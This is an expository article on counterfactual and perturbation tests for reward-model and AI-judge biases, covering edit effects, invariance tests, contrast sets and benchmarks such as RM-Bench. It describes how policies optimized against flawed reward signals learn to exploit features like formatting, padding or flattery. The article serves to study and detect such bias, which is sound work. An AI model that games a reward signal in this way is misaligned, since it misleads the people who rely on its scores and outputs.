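# Counterfactual and perturbation methods for diagnosing reward model biases

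## Reward models and the features that move their scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers use these scores to train and compare language models. A large neural network computes the score, so nobody can simply look inside to see why one answer scored 2.1 and another 3.4. Investigators use counterfactual and perturbation methods to look for the reason by experiment. They change one property of a response, or reword it while keeping its meaning, and record any change in the score. The usual worry is that the score rises with something people do not value much, such as padding or flattery, and that a language model in training will learn to supply it.

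### From pairwise choices to a score

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, by having labellers read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly.

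To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden positive strength, and that a response with strength p₁ beats one with strength p₂ with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

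where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, the score r. In training, the developer runs it on the chosen and the rejected response and computes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher, and large when the rejected one does. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over many thousands of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences.

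A reward model can lower that loss by using any property that helps predict the labellers' choices, whether or not the property makes a response more accurate or helpful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several widely used reward models. Among pairs in which only one response used list-style formatting, the labellers had chosen the formatted response 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information about those pairs would minimise its loss by scoring the formatted response about 0.64 points higher, since σ(0.64) is roughly 0.655. Real reward models have plenty of other information, so this calculation only illustrates how a preference for lists can enter a score without anyone intending it.

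The formula also uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to a question about exercise therefore changes no predicted choice. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences, and the same best policy under the standard training objective. So the training gives no basis for concluding that an answer about exercise that scores 3.4 is better than an answer about taxes that scores 1.2.

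In practice, the overall level of a reward model's scores on a prompt evidently carries some information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took six reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score on separate reference responses to the same prompt. This does not change the ranking within any prompt. When they then kept the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, the human-rated helpfulness of the kept set fell for all six models compared with selection on the original scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But pairwise training does not guarantee that levels are informative, so comparing responses to the same prompt is a much more reliable way to measure a feature's effect on the score.

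### AI judges, and what the scores are for

An AI judge does a similar job without the special training. It is a language model prompted to score a response or choose between two. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to give a short explanation, and to finish with a verdict for one response, the other, or a tie. It also tells the model to ignore the length and order of the responses, but whether the model does so has to be tested.

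The difference affects what a test can measure. A reward model scores each response, so an investigator can measure how much an edit changes the score. A judge that only picks winners shows only how often the edited response wins, so a feature that always decides the comparison by a small margin looks the same as one that always decides it by a large margin. Asking for ratings helps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled ten rating digits from each of their closed judges and averaged them. Changing the wording of a judge's instructions may also change how it judges, and a reward model has no comparable instructions.

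People use both kinds of score in three main ways. In evaluation, they compare language models by how often each one's responses win. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a single prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The language model's parameters don't change. In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, writes responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point. Here, β denotes optimization pressure, the strength of the push toward high scores, so a larger β means a stronger push. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty, which reverses its meaning. In best-of-N sampling, increasing N strengthens the push.

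### A list about exercise

A feature is any property of a response that one can describe, such as its length, a flattering opening, technical terms or a list. Some features, like helpfulness, also depend on the prompt. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE* that a recipe is helpful in reply to a question about cooking but useless in reply to one about history.

Changing one feature of a response without changing anything else can be hard, even when the feature is list formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues answer the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" with the sentence "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood." Presenting the same three benefits as bullet points would change the formatting and keep the content. But their list version also changes "improved mood" to "mood elevation", so the two answers differ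 in vocabulary as well as layout.

With this pair in hand, someone who suspects a reward model of favouring lists could be asking any of four things:

1. Do high-scoring responses tend to be lists?
2. Does turning a plain answer into a list raise its score?
3. Should it?
4. Will a policy optimized against the score write more lists?

A feature can be common in high-scoring responses, and become more common under optimization, without affecting the score. In an invented example, a reward model gives one point for each benefit of exercise that a response mentions, and layout has no effect on the score. The policy writes a list half the time, and its lists mention four benefits while its plain answers mention three. The high-scoring responses are therefore all lists, but reformatting a plain answer as a list doesn't change its score. Best-of-2 sampling still raises the share of lists from 50%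 to 75%, because it returns a plain answer only when both samples are plain, which happens a quarter of the time. Best-of-4 sampling raises it to 94%.

Conversely, best-of-2 sampling can make lists less common even when the reward model favors list formatting. Suppose the reward model gives one point per benefit named and adds half a point for list formatting, while the policy names two benefits in its lists and three in its plain answers. Reformatting any plain answer as a list would raise its score by half a point. But the policy's lists score 2.5 and its plain answers score 3, so best-of-2 cuts the share of lists from 50% to 25%.

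Neither explanation shows whether lists deserve a higher score. Bullets may well suit someone skimming for the main points, but they don't suit someone who needs a sentence to paste into an essay.

### Four kinds of measurement

With a set of scored responses labeled for whether they have a feature, one can check whether the feature is associated with high scores by subtracting the average score of the responses without it from the average score of those with it. Reber and colleagues explain why this difference can't be read as the feature's influence on the score. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, a comparison by sentiment picks up the effect of typos too, and it can show a large gap even if sentiment has no influence on the score. If the dataset spans many prompts, the difference also reflects the arbitrary level of each prompt's scores.

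Comparing outputs to the same prompt controls for differences between prompts, but not for other differences between the outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example from production. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, so investigators compared outputs to the same task with and without those words. One reward signal, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This was enough to identify the responsible signal. It does not establish that the word "goblin" itself raised the scores, since outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other respects too.

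Testing whether a feature raises the score requires adding or removing it while keeping the rest of the response fixed. The average change in score is the edit effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses that contained a given format, removed the format, and presented 200 such pairs per format to each of several reward models and judges. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the version with the list in 50.5% of pairs, compared with 75.75% for GPT-4 Turbo and 88.75% for Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to judge. The effect of lists on the score therefore depends on the scorer. The effect also depends on the format, since ArmoRM preferred the version with bold text in 98% of pairs.

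Reward-model scores alone cannot show whether a feature *should* raise the score. That requires an outside standard, commonly human judgment on the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models they tested preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of cases, but the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, so a large edit effect is not necessarily a bad one. This was the lowest disagreement for any of the five features, and for vagueness and jargon it exceeded 50%. Zhang and colleagues use a different standard and expect an unbiased scorer to split such pairs evenly, while Bharadwaj and colleagues expect it to match the human rate. A strong preference for lists fails the first test but may pass the second.

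The direct way to find out whether a policy will produce more lists is to optimize it against the reward model and count them. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to favour bold text and lists and then optimized policies against it, the policies used both formats more often. The increase was larger when the reward model scored fresh responses from the policy throughout training than when it scored a single batch at the start. They also trained a control reward model on data from which they had removed every response with bold text or lists. On 200 edited pairs, this model picked the list 51% of the time. They then used it to choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and trained a policy on those choices with direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and colleagues that skips the reinforcement learning loop. The policy still wrote more lists than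 it had before training. Perhaps lists tended to accompany other features that the reward model scored highly. It is also possible that 200 pairs were too few to reveal a slight preference, which optimization then amplified.

Theory supports the first explanation. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that under weak optimization pressure a feature becomes more common when, among the starting policy's own responses to a prompt, those with the feature score higher on average than those without it. This condition does not include the edit effect. It depends on what else tends to accompany the feature in the policy's own responses, and responses from other models may give a misleading picture of that. The size of the shift also depends on how much the starting policy varies in its use of the feature. If it almost never writes lists, there are few for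 the reward to select. Under strong pressure, the averages can mislead, because a few list responses with exceptionally high scores can outweigh a lower average. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that standard benchmarks on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably distinguish between reward models that lead to quite different policies.

Behavior learned from a reward can spread to prompts where the reward was not applied. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate with and without that request.

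## Invariance and sensitivity tests in earlier language research

Between 2018 and 2020, before the method was used on reward models, researchers tested classifiers by editing a text slightly and checking whether the model's verdict changed. A classifier assigns a text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The researchers required the label to stay the same when an edit preserved the meaning (invariance) and to change when an edit altered the meaning in a way that mattered for the task (sensitivity).

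Invariance and sensitivity tests are both necessary, because a model can pass one kind by failing the other. A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass every invariance test but fail every sensitivity test. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found a milder version of this problem in real classifiers. Defences that stopped tiny, meaningless changes from altering the output also made the classifiers less accurate on small changes that did alter the correct answer. Developers of reward models could face the same trade-off, since some now train for invariance directly. For instance, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, pairs both with an unrelated question, and labels them a tie.

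### Shortcuts in the training data

This research grew out of doubts about models' good results. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction), or neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed photo captions to crowd workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

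Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label, even though the task should be impossible without the premise. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied sources, it reached 52% to 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

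The crowd workers had left clues, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate part of it or write that the people are sleeping, so words like "nobody" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose, which made them longer. The labellers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data preferred lists, which gives any reward model trained on their choices a similar clue.

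An artifact in the data doesn't prove that a particular model relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test examples into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. One would expect this gap if the model used the artifacts, but the second group may also contain harder examples.

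Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't solve it either. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone and found that it was 88% accurate on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI. Test pairs written by a language model for a reward model are likely to contain similar artifacts.

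*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models use a shortcut, predicting entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support this rule and only 261 contradict it. The paper's test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", although the words are identical.

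BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, it scored at least 95%. Where the shortcut fails, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% on three versions of the rule, though guessing would give 50%. On pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the judge and the lawyer, it scored 0%. Difficulty alone can't explain this gap, because crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI but were about equally accurate on its two halves, at 75% and 77%.

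When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. They then repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the added data, and the results were mixed. In one case, the added data included many passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that did entail the hypothesis, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

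### Edits that change the right answer

Template sentences about judges and lawyers are very unlike ordinary text. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead paid crowd workers to edit real film reviews. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a sports film's "worst ever" scene to its "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

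A small neural network trained on about 1,700 original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Simpler models trained on the same reviews gave weight to words such as "romantic", which tended to appear in positive reviews, and "horror", which tended to appear in negative ones. The editors left these words in place because a film's genre doesn't make a review of it favourable. The edited pairs thus separate the features that make a review positive from those that merely tend to accompany positive reviews. Kaushik and colleagues call an association spurious if changing the feature would not change whether the label applies.

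Training on original and edited reviews together raised the small network's accuracy on edited reviews to 92.0%, compared with 59.6% when it was trained on the same total number of original reviews. But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that, for natural language inference, edited examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust. Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editors change only some of the features that matter, so a model trained on their edits may fail to learn the others. The edits can also strengthen spurious correlations already in the data.

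These problems concern training, and the case for using edited pairs as tests is stronger. But Kaushik and colleagues' data also show how hard it is to change only one thing in a text. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the positions that either changed were changed by both, so a text has no single "opposite" version. BERT could also tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where chance is 50%, so the edits had evidently left some trace. In a reward model test, such a trace would be an off-target change, and the score might respond to it instead of to the intended feature.

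Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. In most cases the experts had built the dataset themselves. They wrote the edits without consulting a model's outputs, to avoid tailoring them to that model's quirks. Each original and its edited versions form a contrast set. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, another model fell from 79.9 to 54.2 points. Human accuracy on the reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%.

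Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right. This exposes errors that average accuracy can hide. If the two examples in each pair have opposite correct answers, a model that always gives the same answer to both has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. The researchers found something close to this in a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. The parser had to decide whether "with" attaches to "demanded" or to "talks" in sentences such as "They demanded talks with great urgency". Its consistency on such cases was 17.3%, although it scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

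### Three kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for writing such tests. The paper applied CheckList's three test types to commercial sentiment classifiers and other models.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral, but Google's classifier failed on 54.2% of such sentences. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. If a customer asks an airline to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not affect the sentiment. Google's classifier failed 20.8% of these location swaps, meaning that the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output one way, or at least not the other. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet aimed at an airline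 should not make the sentiment more positive, but adding negative phrases like this raised Google's score by more than 0.1 for 34.6% of tweets.

Each type has a counterpart for a reward model. Suppose the prompt again asks about the health benefits of regular exercise:

| Test type | Sentiment classifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral. | An answer that mentions better heart health should outscore one claiming that exercise weakens the heart. |
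| Invariance | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not change the label. | Naming the same three benefits in a different order should barely change the score. |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame" should not make the sentiment more positive. | Adding "Exercise also makes bones brittle" should not raise the score. |

Minimum functionality tests need the most adjustment. They compare a classifier's output with a correct label, but a single response has no correct score, so the reward model version has to compare two responses. The other two types transfer more easily because they only concern how the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues took them from metamorphic testing, a technique that software engineers use when they can't check an output directly. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) calls this difficulty the test oracle problem. For example, a programmer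 may not know the sine of 1.3 to fifteen decimal places, but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that returns clearly different values for the two has a bug.

CheckList's tolerance of 0.1 also has to be converted for reward models, because reward scores, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of about 0.4 points raises the predicted preference from 50% to 60%, so 0.4 points roughly matches CheckList's 0.1. *Reward Auditor* (2025) avoids a fixed cut-off by testing statistically whether a perturbation shifts a reward model's confidence across many examples.

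Tests can also change the prompt and keep the responses fixed. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) adapted contrast sets to reward models by pairing similar prompts that need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Given one prompt and both answers, reward models with 7 billion parameters scored the right answer higher in 53.6% of cases, barely above chance. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, chose the right answer in 82.8% of cases.

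In a second version, Shen and colleagues kept the answer fixed and checked whether reward models scored it higher with its own prompt than with the other one. The models did so 49.4% of the time. This result is harder to interpret as a failure to understand the prompts, because scores on different prompts aren't reliably comparable. A reward model could rank the answers to each prompt perfectly and still fail this test.

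### What does not carry over

Almost everyone would agree that "Cuba" and "Canada" are interchangeable in a test of sentiment, but people often disagree about how an edit to a response should affect its score. Suppose we add "Great question!" to the start of the answer about exercise. This could be an invariance test, because the facts stay the same. It could also be a directional test, but people who consider the phrase padding would expect a slightly lower score, while people who value friendliness would expect a slightly higher one.

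Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, faced this problem with automatic metrics, programs that score machine-written translations, summaries and other texts. They wrote 34 templates for edits that target 18 aspects of quality. One template swaps names, turning "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into "Kate is the director of Titanic". They then asked people how much they would change their own score after such an edit, and compared this with the change in the metric's score. The two changes differed for several kinds of edit. This approach still needs no correct score for any single text, but it requires new human judgments for each kind of edit. A less laborious option, which Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) use in *reWordBench*, is to make the same edit to a better and a worse response and check that the better one still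 scores higher.

The other difference is that training a policy acts as a search for the reward model's errors. Some classifiers, such as spam filters, also face people searching for their errors, but for a reward model the search is part of normal use. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain an odd phrase that earns an undeserved score, high enough to beat any response without it. A test on 200 ordinary responses would include about two with the phrase, and would have a 13% chance of including none. Best-of-100 sampling would return a response with the phrase 63% of the time.

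## Counterfactual pairs and the effect of changing one feature

Suppose we turn the plain answer about exercise into a bulleted list and its score rises by half a point. The same edit might lower another answer's score, so one pair is weak evidence about the reward model in general. The edit effect is therefore the average change in score over many pairs.

### Defining the edit effect

Reber and colleagues take their definition from causal statistics, where it goes by the name of average treatment effect. Let X be a prompt, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be two versions of one response, identical except that Y(1) has the feature and Y(0) lacks it. If R is the reward model's score, then

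edit effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where E stands for the average over the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses under examination. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary level of that prompt's scores cancels out. For judges that only pick winners, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, count 1 when the judge prefers the version with the feature, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.5 means no preference.

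A dataset contains only one version of each response, and somebody has to write the other. If the response already has the feature, the editor removes it. The average difference over these responses is the effect on the treated (ATT),

ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1],

where W = 1 marks responses that had the feature to begin with. If the response lacks the feature, the editor adds it, and the average over these responses is the effect on the untreated (ATU), with W = 0 in the formula. The overall edit effect is the average of the ATT and the ATU, weighted by the number of responses of each kind.

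The ATT and the ATU can even have opposite signs. In an invented example, a reward model adds one point for bullets when a response covers separate items, like the benefits of exercise, and subtracts half a point when it makes a connected argument. Of 100 responses, 40 are bulleted lists and 60 are plain. Separate items make up the content of 36 of the lists but only 15 of the plain responses. On average, the bullets raise the scores of the existing lists by 0.85 points (the ATT), but adding bullets to the plain responses would lower their scores by 0.125 (the ATU). The overall edit effect is about 0.27. Zhang and colleagues measured the ATT by stripping the formatting from responses that already had it. In this example, their method would not show that bullets lower the scores of most plain responses.

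Real edits also work better in one direction than the other. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest why a reward model had preferred one response to another. They tested each suggested feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and by removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. For one reward model, FsfairX, suggestions from the best version of their language model passed the adding test 65% of the time, the removing test 59%, and both 48%. So about a quarter of the features that raised the score when added failed to lower it when removed. Clumsy edits probably caused some of these failures.

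The measured effect of a feature also depends on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. On 512 varied prompts, it favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts asking for a how-to guide, it also strongly favoured lists.

### Why average scores mislead

It is much easier to skip the editing and compare the average scores of responses with and without the feature. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimator:

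naive difference = E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0].

To see what it measures, add and subtract the average score that the responses with the feature would have had without it. This gives

naive difference = ATT + (E[R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1] − E[R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]).

The term in brackets is the gap between the two groups that would remain if no response had the feature. Anything that tends to accompany the feature can produce this gap.

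In one of Reber and colleagues' film reviews, a sentence beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6, and a correctly spelled version scored −5.6. Suppose a reward model deducts two points for typos and ignores sentiment, and that 30% of the negative reviews contain typos but 10% of the positive ones do. Typos then lower the negative average by 0.6 points and the positive average by 0.2. The naive difference is 0.4 points in favour of positive reviews, although the edit effect of sentiment is zero. Collecting more reviews would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

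Reber and colleagues produced this error on purpose. They put typos into reviews that began with a vowel, and the naive estimator made an initial vowel look more harmful as they added more typos. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly, although the classifier stayed the same.

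With real reward models, the naive estimator gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than edited pairs did after correction for the rewriter's errors, and smaller effects for sentiment. The choice of method can therefore change how well an attempt to reduce a bias appears to have worked. For example, one reward model was designed to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including a preference for length, but the edited pairs showed a smaller improvement on length than the naive estimator did.

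*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a similar case in which two Gemma models judged the same texts. Length and style were the strongest observable predictors of the gap between their scores. The researchers then edited the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps. Shortening them to a median of 69% of their length, while keeping the technical claims and numbers, changed the gap by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21. Removing hedges and emphasis changed it by 0.04. Length therefore helped predict the gap but had little or no effect on it. Length could still shift both judges' scores together, since the experiment measured only the gap.

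### Holding everything else fixed

The definition requires two responses that are identical except for one feature. For some features, no such pair exists.

The extra words in a longer response must repeat something, add something or pad. An example from He and colleagues lengthens "You can expect around 70% accuracy" by adding a sentence that says accuracy after the update is expected to "remain at approximately the 70% level". This makes the answer repetitive as well as longer. It may also mislead, because "remain" suggests that accuracy was 70% before the update, when it was 68%. If the longer answer gets a lower score, the cause may be the repetition or the misleading wording rather than the length.

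In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to pad scientific claims without changing what they asserted. Three annotators compared each original with its padded version, without knowing which was which. In 31 of 46 pairs, a majority thought the strength of the claim had changed. The model had added phrases like "as is well known", which sound empty but assert something new. Three rounds of better instructions did not solve the problem, but an automatic check for a list of such phrases reduced the number to 5 of 46. Even then, one annotator thought that a short explanation of a term changed the claim in 32 pairs, while the other two almost never did. The three rarely disagreed about changes to format, register or word order.

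Confidence is hard to separate from content for a different reason. Deleting "may" from "the method may improve performance in this basin" makes the sentence more confident but also strengthens its claim. In 48 of 58 such deletions, most annotators agreed that the new sentence claimed more. Chen and colleagues therefore treat removing a hedge as an edit that *should* change a judge's verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts assertiveness among the features irrelevant to quality, giving the example "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." Both choices are reasonable for their own examples, because "undoubtedly" adds little to a false claim that was already unhedged, while "may" is often needed to keep a scientific claim accurate. An edit effect for "confidence" averaged over both kinds of sentence is hard to interpret.

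An investigator can't change a response's helpfulness while holding all its other features fixed, because helpfulness depends on features such as accuracy, relevance and clarity. The investigator therefore has to decide which features are part of helpfulness and which merely accompany it and should be held fixed. Length could belong to either group. Replacing a useless sentence with a useful one of the same length keeps length fixed, but it rules out adding information to a short answer, which is the most obvious way to make it more helpful.

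In practice, the instruction given to the rewriter determines what counts as part of the feature. Reber and colleagues compare "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" with a longer version that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification. The longer version makes added material part of the feature, so using the two instructions measures different effects, even if both are called "helpfulness". Some instructions make no sense for some responses. When they asked for changes in the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrites contained the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". They recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until it produces the intended change.

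Even a well-chosen instruction cannot change a feature without also changing the words that express it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions. The language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the gender swap and 14.1% of the time after a paraphrase of one sentence, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. The paper recommends comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text.

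The edit effect is less vulnerable to this problem than a count of changed answers. It averages positive and negative differences, so random effects of wording largely cancel out over many pairs, but consistent effects remain. For example, if a rewriter corrects typos whenever it edits, every edited version gets the same undeserved advantage. Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three companies, which guards against the tendencies of any one rewriter but not those they share. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite each response twice, so that both versions in a pair have been through the rewriter.

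### Templates, rewriters and grids

The simplest way to make pairs is with a template, such as adding "Great question!" to the start of every response. The edit is the same every time and needs no rewriter, but the result applies only to that phrase and may not hold for other kinds of flattery. Features like clarity can't be changed with a template.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o write the edits instead. They gave it two responses to a prompt and a list of 15 features, including verbosity, assertiveness, correctness and harmlessness. For each feature, GPT-4o identified the relevant words, then rewrote the response, focusing on those words, to make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. Jiang and colleagues recorded how often each kind of edit reversed the reward model's preference,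 separately for the two responses.

One study tested three small reward models. On prompts from a harmlessness dataset, the only model trained on that dataset was especially sensitive to edits that made the better response more harmful, which suggests that the method works. A less expected result was that the same model gave a good answer about betting on dog fights a higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user.

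However, a reversal depends on the original gap between the responses' scores as well as on the edit. A two-point edit effect can reverse a one-point lead but not a three-point lead. A feature with a large edit effect can therefore have a low reversal rate because the original scores were far apart.

A grid crosses style with correctness. For RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, prepared a correct and a wrong answer to each prompt, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. (In the safety questions, "correct" means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.) A reward model should score every correct version above every wrong one. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard if the wrong one does:

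| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

A hard comparison sets the effect of correctness against the effect of style:

R(correct, concise) − R(wrong, detailed) = [R(correct, concise) − R(wrong, concise)] − [R(wrong, detailed) − R(wrong, concise)].

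Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an answer about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model gave the correct answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by 0.01 to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's score.

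Of the nearly 40 reward models tested, the one with the best overall average was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Another model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, was right in only 57.5% of easy comparisons but 69.4% of hard ones. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was the highest among the top 20 models, apparently because it preferred plainer answers. This preference would look like resistance to style if accuracy on hard comparisons were the only measure.

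The grid doesn't isolate style perfectly. GPT-4o wrote the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, so they also contain less information. It made the plain-text versions by removing the Markdown and was instructed not to change the content. But the average correct answer to the safety questions fell from 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 172, which is probably too large a drop to come from removing formatting alone. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), for example, uses it to test a method of reducing bias.

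### Newer tests for judges and reward models

Recent benchmarks often focus on hard comparisons. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations or professional formatting to wrong answers and makes the correct answers less impressive. This tests whether a judge still prefers the correct answer when both have been edited, but it cannot show how much each edit contributed.

JudgeBiasBench, from Zhou and colleagues, tests 11 AI judges and 7 reward models for 12 suspected biases. It starts with pairs of responses in which people have already chosen the better one. For features such as length, formatting and flattery, a rewriter removes the feature from the better response and adds it to the worse one. A stronger language model then compares the edited responses, and Zhou and colleagues keep only the pairs where it still agrees with the human choice. Other tests use templates, such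 as a note that 90% of people prefer the worse response. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit.

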